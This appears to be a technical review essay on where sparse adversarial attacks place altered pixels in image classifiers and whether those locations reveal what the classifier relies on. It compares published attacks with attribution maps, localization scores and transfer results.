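# Where sparse attacks place their pixels and what this reveals about classifier reliance

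## Sparse attacks, attribution maps and what reliance can mean

An image classifier is a program that uses the colour values of a picture to score each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "fox" or "fire engine". The label with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial attack alters a correctly classified picture so that the prediction becomes wrong. Many attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may change each of them a great deal. In a picture of a cat, those pixels may lie on the cat, along its outline, in patterned fur or grass, or in empty sky, and researchers have drawn conclusions about the classifier from their positions.

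### What a sparse attack changes

A sparse attack chooses which pixels to change and what new value to give each one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of how such attacks search, represents these choices as (S, v), where S is the support, the set of changed positions, and v holds the change at each position in S. The new value can be anything the image format allows, including pure black or bright red.

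Counting the changes needs some care with colour pictures, because each position holds three values (red, green and blue). Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count positions. For an original picture x and an altered picture y, with i running over positions and j over the three channels, their formula amounts to:

pixel count = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]

The bracket equals 1 where a colour value differs and 0 otherwise. The maximum makes each changed position count once, however many of its channels changed. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives the channel count. A 224 by 224 pixel picture, a common input size for classifiers of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), has 50,176 positions and 150,528 colour values. An attack that changes all three channels at 50 positions has a pixel count of 50 and a channel count of 150. An attack that changes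 50 colour values could have a pixel count anywhere from 17 to 50.

Papers do not always distinguish between counting colour values and counting pixels. *AutoAdversary* (2022) defines its count over an array of width, height and channels, but describes the result as a number of pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) distinguishes element-wise sparsity (few colour values) from pixel-wise sparsity (few positions). It also adds group-wise sparsity, in which a penalty makes the attack either change a whole block of adjacent pixels or leave it alone.

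The margin, which measures how far a prediction is from failing, is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat 7.1 for "cat", 5.4 for "fox" and 3.0 for "dog", the margin is 1.7. An attack can bring it below zero by lowering the "cat" score, raising the "fox" score, or both, and the list of changed positions alone does not show which it did. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong label, from targeted ones, which seek a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. For the same picture, a targeted attack may change quite different positions depending on whether the target is "fox" or "fire engine".

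Finding the smallest set of pixel positions that works is NP-hard, as the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. Trying every set is infeasible, and practical attacks therefore search only some of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes each attack as a proposal plus an acceptance rule: the program builds a candidate from the current support and values, then keeps or discards it.

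The changes an attack can propose depend on the attacker's access. With access to gradients, the attacker can compute how fast the margin would change with each colour value and target the values where it changes fastest. With access to scores only, the attacker has to try changes and look at the output. Sparse-RS does this by swapping some of the current pixels for others at random and keeping the swap if the loss (the margin or a similar quantity) goes down. The one-pixel attack, which also uses only scores, evolves a population of candidate positions and colours, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The current evaluation standard, sparse-AutoAttack, runs two gradient-based attacks and Sparse-RS on the same pictures because each fails in different cases. The support an attack finds may be only one of many sets of pixels that would work.

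### How attribution maps score a pixel

An attribution map scores how much each pixel or region of an image matters to a prediction. Researchers often compare attacked pixels with these maps, and the result depends on which map they choose.

Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given picture it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score. One backward pass computes all the derivatives, and for colour pictures Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among the three channels. They also noted that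 large derivatives mark the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, which is close to a description of what an attack looks for.

But the approximation holds for small changes, and a sparse attack makes large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the margin change predicted from the gradient for a pixel added partway through a search with the change that followed. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 for nine classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images and −0.21 to 0.04 for five ImageNet classifiers. The gradient can also be zero at an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole rise.

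Class activation mapping (CAM) works on a coarser scale. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small learned filters. The last of these layers outputs feature maps, grids that show where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. CAM requires a network that then pools each feature map Aₖ into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Applying the same weights wₖ before pooling gives a value Σₖ wₖAₖ(p) at each grid position p, and these values add up to the class score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the restriction on the network's design. It weights each feature map by the derivative of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over positions, and sets negative totals to zero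 so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. In both papers the grid is typically 14 by 14 and is then stretched to the size of the picture. On a 224 by 224 input, each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, so both maps are too coarse to distinguish an attacked pixel from its immediate neighbours.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region counts as important if covering it makes that probability drop sharply. In one picture, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the prediction to "tennis ball". The result depends on the size of the patch and the choice of grey to fill it. The method also tests only one patch at a time. *Towards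 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that removing features one by one misses their joint effects, and that no map with one number per feature can capture every such interaction.

### Three meanings of reliance

"The classifier relies on this pixel" can mean that the pixel's current value supports the prediction, that some other value would change the prediction, or that the pixel is part of a pattern the classifier learned because the pattern predicts the label.

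A toy example shows how the first two differ. Suppose a picture has two grey pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the margin is 0.5 + a − 2b. At a = 0.8 and b = 0, the margin is 1.3, of which a contributes 0.8 and b contributes nothing. Turning a black lowers the margin only to 0.5, so the prediction stands, but turning b white lowers it to −0.7 and changes the prediction. A sparse attack limited to one pixel can therefore succeed only by changing b.

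The attribution methods disagree on the same example. Gradient saliency ranks b first because its derivative has size 2, while a's has size 1. Another common method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which gives 0 for b and 0.8 for a. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) calls the derivative sensitivity and the product attribution, and treats them as different definitions of an important feature. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) considers plain gradients unsuitable for explaining what a feature contributed to a particular prediction.

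However, b contributes nothing only if black is the neutral value. Compared with a white pixel, its darkness adds 2 points of margin. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* warns that some methods assign zero to every zero input, even where the zero matters. So a pixel supports a prediction only in comparison with some alternative value. Someone drawing an occlusion map fixes that value in advance, usually at something bland, while an attacker searches for a damaging one. A stricter notion avoids the choice by requiring a sufficient pixel set, a set of pixels that, held at their values, keeps the prediction fixed whatever the others are.

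The learned pattern depends on the training data as well as on the single picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that could use the car's body or the highway behind it. Both predict the label in the training photographs, and ordinary training does nothing to stop the network from using the highway.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested for this kind of dependence by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs, filling the holes, and pasting the objects back at chosen sizes. When the object was centred and shrunk to a sixteenth of the picture, a standard network (ResNet-50) got 38.6% right on the original backgrounds and 8.7% on randomly chosen ones. Part of that drop may come from misleading cues in the new backgrounds rather than the loss of helpful ones, but either way the network had learned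 to use the background. Some learned patterns are also fragile. These patterns, called non-robust features, predict the label on ordinary data but stop doing so under the perturbations that an attacker may use.

A sparse attack directly shows only one of these three properties, that other values would change the prediction. The attack produces those values, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the altered picture. This result applies to the support as a whole. If 50 changed pixels flip a label together, it does not follow that each was necessary, still less that any of them is a vulnerable pixel, one that can flip the prediction when it alone is changed. Concluding what the classifier used on the unaltered picture, or what it learned in training, requires further argument.

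### Measuring where the pixels fall

Knowing that most attacked pixels lie on the object means little without knowing how big the object is. The enrichment ratio corrects for size by dividing the share of attacked pixels in a region by the share of the image that the region covers. If 70% of the attacked pixels lie on an object that fills 35% of the image, the ratio is 2. If the object instead fills 70% of the image, the ratio is 1, which is the average for pixels scattered at random.

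The 35% is realistic. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object takes up 35.8% of the image area in the average category of the challenge's localization data, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older collection. Fatima and colleagues, who also used bounding boxes, put the ImageNet average nearer to half, and at one half the ratio in the example falls to 1.4. A box also includes the background in its corners, so a study that traces the object's outline will get a smaller area, and possibly fewer attacked pixels inside it, than one that uses boxes. The highest possible ratio also depends on the object's size. An object that fills 70% of the picture cannot score above 1.43 even if every attacked pixel lands on it, so averages over pictures with objects of very different sizes are hard to interpret.

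Another difficulty is that people tend to centre what they photograph. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls this "photographer bias". *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) finds that objects cluster near the centre in several standard datasets, most clearly in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the edges of every picture are black. An attack that favours the centre can therefore seem to favour the object. For example, an attack might, for some technical reason, change only pixels in the central 112 by 112 square, a quarter of a 224 by 224 picture. If the object covered that square and filled 35% of the picture, every attacked pixel would lie on it, and the enrichment ratio would be about 2.9 even though the object had no effect on where the attack placed its pixels. A fairer comparison would draw random pixels at the same distances from the centre as the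 attacked ones and count how many hit the object.

### Three readings of the locations

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) shows why the pixel locations can be interpreted in more than one way. When the attack had to change whole blocks, the blocks generally covered the areas that CAM marked as important, but when it could pick single pixels, some of them were outside the object.

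Attacked pixels may mark what the classifier uses to recognise the object. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* encourage this view by presenting block-wise attacks as a way of explaining networks. The pixels may instead be weak points, where an extreme value changes the prediction even though the pixels there need not matter to it on ordinary pictures. Or the locations may be largely products of the attack's own search and constraints. This must be partly true of the version that Croce and Hein built to be hard to see, because it cannot change areas of uniform colour.

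## The view that attacked pixels show which parts of an object the classifier uses

The argument for reading attacked pixels as an explanation is that a sparse attack can change only a few pixels or blocks, so it has to find the ones that lower the margin most. If a network recognises a goose mainly by its head, an attack should need fewer changes there than on the wings or the water. The support, meaning the set of changed pixels, is then a map of the evidence for "goose". Unlike a saliency map, it also includes a test, since changing those pixels changes the label.

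If this view is right, the attacked pixels should fall on the object, mostly on its distinctive parts. Their locations should agree with maps that other methods produce and shift sensibly when the attacker targets a different wrong label. They should also occasionally reveal an unexpected cue. There is published evidence for each of these predictions, but much of it consists of example pictures.

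### Block penalties and class activation maps

StrAttack, the method in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divides the picture into square blocks and adds a group-sparsity penalty to the quantity that the attack minimises:

penalty = Σ_G √(Σ_{i∈G} δᵢ²)

G runs over the blocks, and δᵢ is the change to colour value i. For ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, each block covers 13 by 13 pixels in all three channels, giving 529 blocks if they do not overlap. The square root makes the penalty smaller when changes share a block. Nine changes of size 1 give a penalty of 9 if they lie in nine different blocks, but only 3 if they lie in the same one.

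In each round, the program calculates this square root for every block. If the result is below a threshold, it sets all the changes in the block to zero. Otherwise, it shrinks them all by the same factor. Because the threshold applies to the block's total, a useful pixel in an otherwise useless block tends to lose its change unless that change is large.

The paper compares StrAttack with the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which minimises the overall size of the change and spreads it over almost the entire picture. In the average ImageNet case, C&W changed 263,140 of the 268,203 colour values. StrAttack changed 52,328, or about a fifth, so it is sparse only relative to C&W.

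When the researchers pruned C&W's attack to its largest changes, keeping as many as StrAttack used, only 6.7% of the altered pictures still fooled the network. They take StrAttack's regions to be "minimally sufficient" for an attack. The regions are sufficient, since the attack succeeds, but the pruning test does not show that they are minimal, because C&W had tuned its large changes to work together with the small ones the researchers removed.

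To measure agreement with an attribution map, the paper turns the map into a mask B, which equals 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. It then computes an interpretability score:

score = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, and B ∘ δ is the perturbation with everything outside the mask set to zero. The score is 1 if all the changes lie inside the mask and 0 if none do. With CAM as the map, the score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W over 500 ImageNet examples.

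Each score is the square root of the share of total squared change that falls inside the mask, not the share of attacked pixels there. Squaring the scores gives shares of roughly 59% for StrAttack and 42% for C&W. A perturbation spread evenly over the picture would score the square root of the fraction of the picture the mask covers, so an even spread would match C&W's 0.65 if the mask covered 42% of the picture.

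The main text does not state the threshold used to turn the CAM into a mask, and the enrichment ratio can't be calculated without the mask's area. The two attacks can still be compared with each other, because the area cancels. StrAttack put about 1.4 times as much of its squared change into the CAM region as C&W did. This is the strongest CAM-based evidence for this view, because it rests on hundreds of examples and the attack did not use the map in its search. It shows that grouped changes follow CAM better than spread-out ones do, but it does not show how much better they follow CAM than random blocks would.

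### Separating where from how much

StrAttack finds the positions and sizes of the pixel changes together, and its positions are those where the penalty leaves a nonzero change. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, Fan, Wu and colleagues made the positions a separate unknown. They wrote the change as G ∘ δ, where δ holds the magnitudes and G is a mask of zeros and ones with exactly k ones. They then searched for the G and δ that produce a chosen wrong label with the smallest overall change.

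Gradient methods move in small steps, so they cannot easily optimize a mask restricted to zeros and ones. Fan and colleagues replaced this restriction with two conditions that can be approached gradually. Each of the N mask entries must lie between 0 and 1, and the mask as a whole must lie at distance √N/2 from the point where every entry is ½. Only masks of zeros and ones meet both conditions. The program alternates between improving the magnitudes with the mask fixed and improving the mask with the magnitudes fixed. Every mask entry starts at 1, so the initial mask treats all positions equally and involves no randomness.

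This design helps the explanatory reading because nobody chose the positions by hand or drew them at random. Fan and colleagues report that the changes fell mainly on the main object, such as the body of an Arabian camel or a spider monkey. They also attacked the same picture towards four different labels and found that some positions changed every time. If a region matters for "spider monkey", attacks should hit it whatever the new label is. They write that the positions show which part of an image is "important but also fragile" for the prediction. Later researchers have tried to separate these two claims.

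The evidence for these locations is a handful of pictures. The numerical results cover 100 ImageNet images with nine target labels each, but they include only counts and magnitudes, which cannot be used to calculate an enrichment ratio. The mask has one entry per colour value, and the attack changed 56,218 of these values in the average ImageNet case, about 21% of the total. Four random masks of that size would share roughly 500 colour values. An overlap between four attacks is therefore informative only if it is clearly larger than that or concentrated on the object, and Fan and colleagues show the overlap only as a picture.

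One of their own experiments shows, though only for a single picture, that changes can fall on an object for reasons other than the classifier's use of it. To make the attack harder to see, they weighted the positions so that changes in smooth areas were penalized more. With equal weights, some of the largest changes to a picture of a conch lay in plain background, but with the new weights, the largest lay mainly on the shell. The network and the target label ("fountain") stayed the same, so the new weights caused the shift.

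### How grouping moves the changes onto the object

The clearest evidence on grouping comes from *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, which ran the same attack with and without grouping. The attack penalises every changed colour value. The penalty starts so high that the attack changes nothing, then falls in stages until the label changes. Each stage starts from the sparse solution of the previous one. No colour value may change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the grouped version, the penalty applies once to each block the attack changes, and further changes within that block add no penalty.

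At each step the program estimates the gain from changing each colour value. Without grouping, it keeps a change if its gain exceeds a threshold. With grouping, it adds up the gains in each block and keeps the block's changes if the sum exceeds the threshold.

Suppose that one pixel in the sky has a gain of 9 and its neighbours have none, while ten adjacent pixels on a dog's face have a gain of 4 each. On the same network, an attack limited to one pixel will change the sky pixel, but an attack limited to one block of ten pixels will change the face, where the total gain is 40, compared with 9 for a block containing the sky pixel.

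The paper's pictures fit this account. In five of the six group-wise attacks it shows next to the CAM of the true label, the changes cover the most discriminative areas of the object (a spaniel, two bee-eaters, a titi monkey and an oxcart). According to the paper, some ungrouped changes lie off the object because the algorithm can find pixels there that contribute more to the attack.

Grouping moves the changes onto the object but takes about three times as many of them. In the average targeted attack on ImageNet, the grouped version changed 7,711 colour values and the ungrouped version 2,706. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 502 and 165. This is a problem for the simplest form of the budget argument, which says that a tight budget drives the changes towards the evidence, because the attack that made fewer changes was the one with pixels off the object.

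A defender can reply that a network recognises a face from a pattern that covers many pixels, so adding up effects over a region measures something closer to what people mean by a part of an object than measuring single pixels does. The defender would then count the ten pixels on the face as evidence of what the classifier uses and treat the isolated pixel in the sky as an oddity of the network.

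That is a reasonable choice of what to measure, but it is made before the attack starts. An average block in the ImageNet experiment covers about 211 pixels, roughly a 15 by 15 square, and CAM also works with coarse regions, so some of the agreement between the attacked blocks and CAM may come from this shared scale. The agreement would be more convincing if the ungrouped attack also placed its pixels on the object.

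The shape of the blocks matters too. The homotopy attack uses superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours, and the grouped version of the attack by Fan and colleagues uses 350 of them per picture. Their edges tend to follow the outlines of objects. If an attack selects three patches on a bird, the changed area will look like part of a bird because of how the segmentation program divided the picture. StrAttack uses square blocks, which do not have this problem.

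In the sixth picture, which shows a killer whale, the paper draws attention to the trainer. It suggests that the network may have learned to associate trainers with killer whales because the two appear together in the training photographs. An explanation should be able to reveal that a classifier uses something other than the object. But the target label was "face powder", and the only human face in the scene would probably be a good place to add evidence for a cosmetic product, whether or not the network uses trainers to recognise whales. The CAM for "killer whale" makes the paper's interpretation more likely, and repeating the attack with other targets would test it.

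### A rule that favours neighbouring pixels

*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) presents a more recent group-wise attack that does not use fixed blocks. The attack starts with a separate penalty for changing each pixel. After every step, it blurs the positions of the pixels changed so far, lowers the penalty by at most half wherever the blur reaches, and raises it everywhere else. In a second phase, it looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, using only pixels whose penalty ended below its starting value.

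With the ImageNet settings, the rule raises the penalty for a pixel far from any change by a factor of 1/0.9 in each of 50 rounds, which multiplies it by about 194 in total. The first few changed pixels may therefore reflect something about the network, but the patches that grow around them are due in good part to the rule.

An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images shows how much the rule affects the clustering of changed pixels. When Sadiku and colleagues lengthened the first phase from 10 to 100 rounds, the average number of separate clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.36, while the number of changed pixels stayed between 1,260 and 1,558 and every attack succeeded. The attack could therefore fool the same network with about sixteen scattered patches or about four larger ones. Someone who took the patches to be the parts the network uses would list different parts for each setting.

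For their main measure of explanation quality, Sadiku and colleagues use StrAttack's interpretability score with a different map, the adversarial saliency map. This map gives each colour value a number based on the derivatives of the target label's score and the true label's score. A high number means that a small change to that value would do much to shift the classifier from the true label to the target label. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, with nine target labels per image on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. GSE scored consistently higher than the other group-wise attacks, and all the group-wise attacks scored higher than two attacks that choose pixels individually, Sparse-RS and a method from Croce and Hein.

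They report the scores as curves, with one point for each percentile at which they cut the map. The percentile fixes the size of the mask, so a reader can compare each score with that of an evenly spread perturbation, which the CAM comparison does not allow. At the 90th percentile, the mask covers about 10% of the colour values, and an evenly spread perturbation would score about 0.32. At the 50th percentile, it would score about 0.71. A score of 0.6 would therefore mean very different things at the two ends of the curve. At the 90th percentile, it would put 36% of the squared change on 10% of the values, an enrichment of 3.6. At the 50th, the enrichment would be 0.72, below the value of 1 for an even spread.

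Even a high enrichment of this kind doesn't show whether the sensitive colour values are on the object, because it includes them wherever they lie in the image. The map is also built from the same kind of derivatives that guide the attack, so some agreement is expected. As evidence of agreement with CAM, Sadiku and colleagues show example pictures in which the changes cover the highlighted parts of the object.

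### Checking against the object instead of a map

In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) objected to using CAM as the ground truth. They argued that CAM and similar methods have several known failure cases, so a low score could come from an error in the map. They instead compared the attacked pixels with ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles that people drew around the labelled object. This tests whether the attack hits the object, rather than whether two methods agree about the network.

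SAIF also separates a mask from the magnitudes of the changes and limits both. Imtiaz and colleagues evaluated it on 5,000 ImageNet images. For the comparison with boxes, they attacked a ResNet-50 network, allowed changes of any size, and set a budget of 2,000 "pixels". These are colour values, so 2,000 of them cover between 667 and 2,000 positions. An important discrepancy is that the heading of the results table gives the budget as 200.

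Their localization score is the overlap between the set A of attacked pixels and the set S of pixels in the box, divided by the size of the two sets combined:

Loc. = |A ∩ S| / (|S| + |A outside S|)

SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones. Three other sparse attacks (SparseFool, GreedyFool and TSAA) scored between 0.001 and 0.006. Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that SAIF's changes correspond best to the object.

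But the score depends heavily on how many pixels an attack changes. A sparse attack changes too few pixels to fill the box, so the score cannot exceed the number of changed pixels divided by the box's area, even if every change falls inside the box. In a 299 by 299 image, a box that covers 35.8% of the image contains about 32,000 pixels. The highest possible score is about 0.06 with 2,000 changes and 0.006 with 200. If the limit was 200 changes, the two attacks that scored 0.006 were close to the maximum for a box of that size.

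SAIF's own scores are above both limits. Pictures with very small boxes could raise the average. SAIF's budget formula also limits the sum of the mask's entries, and since these may be fractions, the mask could mark more than k colour values. Either way, a higher score may mean more changed pixels rather than better placed ones. For example, if the box has 30,000 pixels, an attack that changes 200 pixels, all inside it, scores 0.007, while an attack that changes 2,000, half of them outside, scores 0.032.

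The paper's pictures also offer some support for the explanatory reading, because several attacks with different search procedures hit similar places. In three untargeted examples, Imtiaz and colleagues describe the competing attacks as leaving conspicuous marks around a leopard's face and along the outlines of a forklift and an albatross. These marks are on or near the object, but three of the competing methods have localization scores close to zero, so the score does not capture this agreement.

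An enrichment ratio would suit this question better than the overlap score. Calculating it requires the share of attacked pixels inside each box and the area of each box, neither of which can be recovered from an average of Loc. Anyone who reran the attack could record both, since the boxes are public.

### How the target label moves the changes

Imtiaz and colleagues attacked the same pictures with two different target labels. The changes gathered on an animal's face when the target was another animal, and usually fell on its body when the target was an inanimate object. They saw this pattern by looking at a small number of images and did not calculate a ratio for faces or bodies.

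The pattern makes sense if the attack changes the features that separate the two labels. Many mammals have four legs and fur, and much of what distinguishes them is in the face. A dog and a bus differ in almost everything, so a large area like the body gives the attack more distinguishing features to change. *Structured Adversarial Attack* includes an example consistent with this explanation, in which StrAttack changed a classifier's label from goose to sorrel (a horse) by altering pixels on the goose's head.

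On this interpretation, the attacked pixels help explain why the classifier chooses "goose" over "horse", which is a narrower question than why it chooses "goose" at all. It would therefore be a mistake to present the result for one target label as showing what the classifier uses in general.

Other examples suggest that some changes have little to do with the original object. When StrAttack turned a handwritten 4 into a 3, it made its largest changes to the pixels that form the shape of a 3. When it turned an ostrich into a unicycle, the changed region matched the unicycle's frame. Such changes add evidence for the new label, and some of the evidence for a 3 has to go where the 4 has no ink. These changes may well show what the network uses to recognise a 3, but they are a poor guide to how it recognised the 4.

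The paper compared the CAMs for the true and target labels before and after the attack, using pictures that contain both objects, such as a pug and a street sign. The attack weakened the region that supported the true label and strengthened the region that supported the target. Imtiaz and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why SAIF's localization score is slightly lower in targeted attacks (0.118) than in untargeted ones (0.126). They say an untargeted attack only has to weaken the true label, while a targeted one also has to introduce features of another. The gap is small, and the problems with the score apply to it too.

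The target label also affects how much of the picture has to change. Sadiku and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 using ten random target labels for each ImageNet picture. On average, the attack changed 3,516 pixels for the easiest label and 21,675, or about a quarter of the picture, for the hardest. The untargeted version needed only 1,629 pixels on the same network. An attack that changes a quarter of the picture can hardly avoid the object, so researchers studying which parts matter should prefer easy targets or untargeted attacks.

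*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* makes the more ambitious claim that its block-wise attack, ATOS, provides counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result, as when a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. Any successful attack identifies such a change, since the network gives the altered picture another label. But a picture has many true counterfactuals. GSE's scattered patches and its larger ones, for example, would both have led to another label. To pick one of them as the explanation, a researcher needs a further criterion, such as the smallest number of pixels or the most recognisable change. The homotopy experiments suggest that these two criteria can select different parts of the picture.

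### Whether the same changes fool other networks

If attacked pixels mark the parts of an object that any good classifier would use, changes made for one network should often fool another. *Structured Adversarial Attack* tested this with 1,000 targeted examples that its method, StrAttack, made for an Inception-v3 network. On six other ImageNet networks, the target label appeared among the five highest-scoring labels in 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 15% to 25% for the C&W attack. StrAttack's advantage was largest on two DenseNet models, but an older attack that changes nearly all pixels did slightly better on a ResNet-50. StrAttack's rates are far above chance for 1,000 possible labels, which suggests that the networks share some of what the attack exploits.

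Later results from Sadiku and colleagues are less favourable. They made targeted attacks for one network and tested them on others, using a ResNet-50, a VGG19 and a Swin transformer, which has a very different design. GSE's success rate was almost 100% on the original network but only 4.26% to 18.3% on the others. StrAttack's transfer rates were similar, at 4.12% to 19.9%, so GSE did not transfer clearly better despite its higher interpretability scores.

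Low transfer is compatible with the view that attacked pixels show which parts of an object a network uses, because an explanation of one network need not apply to another. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that the attacked regions are simply the distinctive parts of the object. Transfer also depends on both the positions and the values of the perturbation. Two networks could both rely on the goose's head but need different colour changes there. To test the positions alone, a researcher would keep the pixel positions from an attack on one network, search for new values on another, and compare the result with random sets of positions of the same size and shape.

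## The view that attacked pixels are weak points, often in the background

An attacked pixel may be a weak point of one network, where an extreme colour disrupts that network's calculation. This would explain why attacks transfer poorly between networks. Such weak points could lie anywhere in the picture, including in sky or water.

The best evidence comes from attacks that change a single pixel. Each successful attack identifies a pixel that can flip the label by itself, so researchers can count these vulnerable pixels in a picture and see where they lie.

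### How the one-pixel attack searches

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes each candidate attack with five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 candidates. It draws their positions evenly from the whole picture and their colours from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the colour range.

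A general search method called differential evolution then improves the candidates in rounds. It builds each new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c, picked at random:

new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

The formula applies to each of the five numbers separately. If a, b and c change the pixels at (10, 12), (20, 8) and (16, 14), the new candidate changes the pixel at (12, 9), and the same formula gives its colour. The program compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the more effective of the two. In an untargeted attack, that is the one that leaves the true class with the lower probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

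In the early rounds, b and c tend to be far apart, so new candidates land all over the image. Once the candidates gather around a promising pixel, b − c shrinks and the search makes only small adjustments there. This helps the search find one good attack but makes it a poor way to count the other pixels that would have worked.

The attack fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures they had classified correctly. It also fooled AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, on 16% of 105 pictures.

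Su and colleagues also tried random changes to random pixels, using a noisier version of CIFAR-10. These fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of pictures, and the researchers concluded that vulnerable pixels are quite common in the first two. However, they give the number of tries per picture as 100 in one place and 80,000 in another. If all pictures were equally vulnerable, the first network's result would mean that about one random change in 150 works if there were 100 tries, or about one in 120,000 if there were 80,000. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how common vulnerable pixels are.

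### Mapping many vulnerable pixels in one run

To find more of them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, changed the search so that candidates near one another count for less. Their method, VrdAttack, divides each candidate's fitness by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

shared fitness of i = Fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

sh(d) = 1 − (d/γ)^α if d < γ, and 0 otherwise

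Fᵢ is the original fitness, which in an untargeted attack is 1 minus the probability of the true class, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels that candidates i and j change. The radius γ sets how close two candidates must be to count as neighbours, and α sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1, and γ to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. They tried several radii and kept the ones that revealed the most vulnerable pixels.

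The sum includes the candidate itself, at distance 0, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full fitness. Suppose a candidate on a ship's hull has a fitness of 0.9 and three others lie 1, 2 and 3 pixels away. With a radius of 4, the sum is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the shared fitness is 0.9 / 2.5 = 0.36. A lone candidate in the sky with a fitness of 0.5 therefore ranks higher.

In each round, VrdAttack combines the old and new candidates and removes the half with the lower shared fitness, but always keeps the candidate with the best original fitness. At the end, it tests every remaining candidate on the image and discards those that do not change the label.

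Zhao and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet18, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures to count the vulnerable pixels and another 1,000 to locate them. In the second set, they separated the object from the background using the segmentation program GrabCut, with a person's help. The values below are for untargeted attacks and come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly from its text.

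| | ResNet18 | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with at least one vulnerable pixel | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Distinct pixels found per vulnerable picture, ten runs of the one-pixel attack | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Distinct pixels found per vulnerable picture, one run of VrdAttack | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Share of vulnerable pixels in the background | 29.2% | 39.6% | 34.7% |
| Vulnerable pictures with at least one such pixel in the background | 60.6% | 67.1% | 66.1% |
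| Average confidence drop, object pixels | 74.1 points | 64.1 points | 55.2 points |
| Average confidence drop, background pixels | 58.3 points | 58.1 points | 47.3 points |

Ten independent runs of the one-pixel attack kept finding the same one to three pixels, which Zhao and colleagues say were often on the object. VrdAttack found about 40 pixels per picture, or 4% of a 32 by 32 image, in roughly a tenth of the time. An attack that searches for the most damaging pixel will therefore tend to hit the object, and the background becomes prominent only when the search must also find other pixels that work.

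The true number of vulnerable pixels is probably higher. VrdAttack keeps only 200 candidates on CIFAR-10, so it cannot report more than 200 pixels. Zhao and colleagues also tested a search that tries all 1,024 positions, with ten candidate colours at each and four rounds to improve them. It found about as many vulnerable pictures but only 23 to 32 vulnerable pixels in each. Since this search tried every position, it must have missed colours that would have worked.

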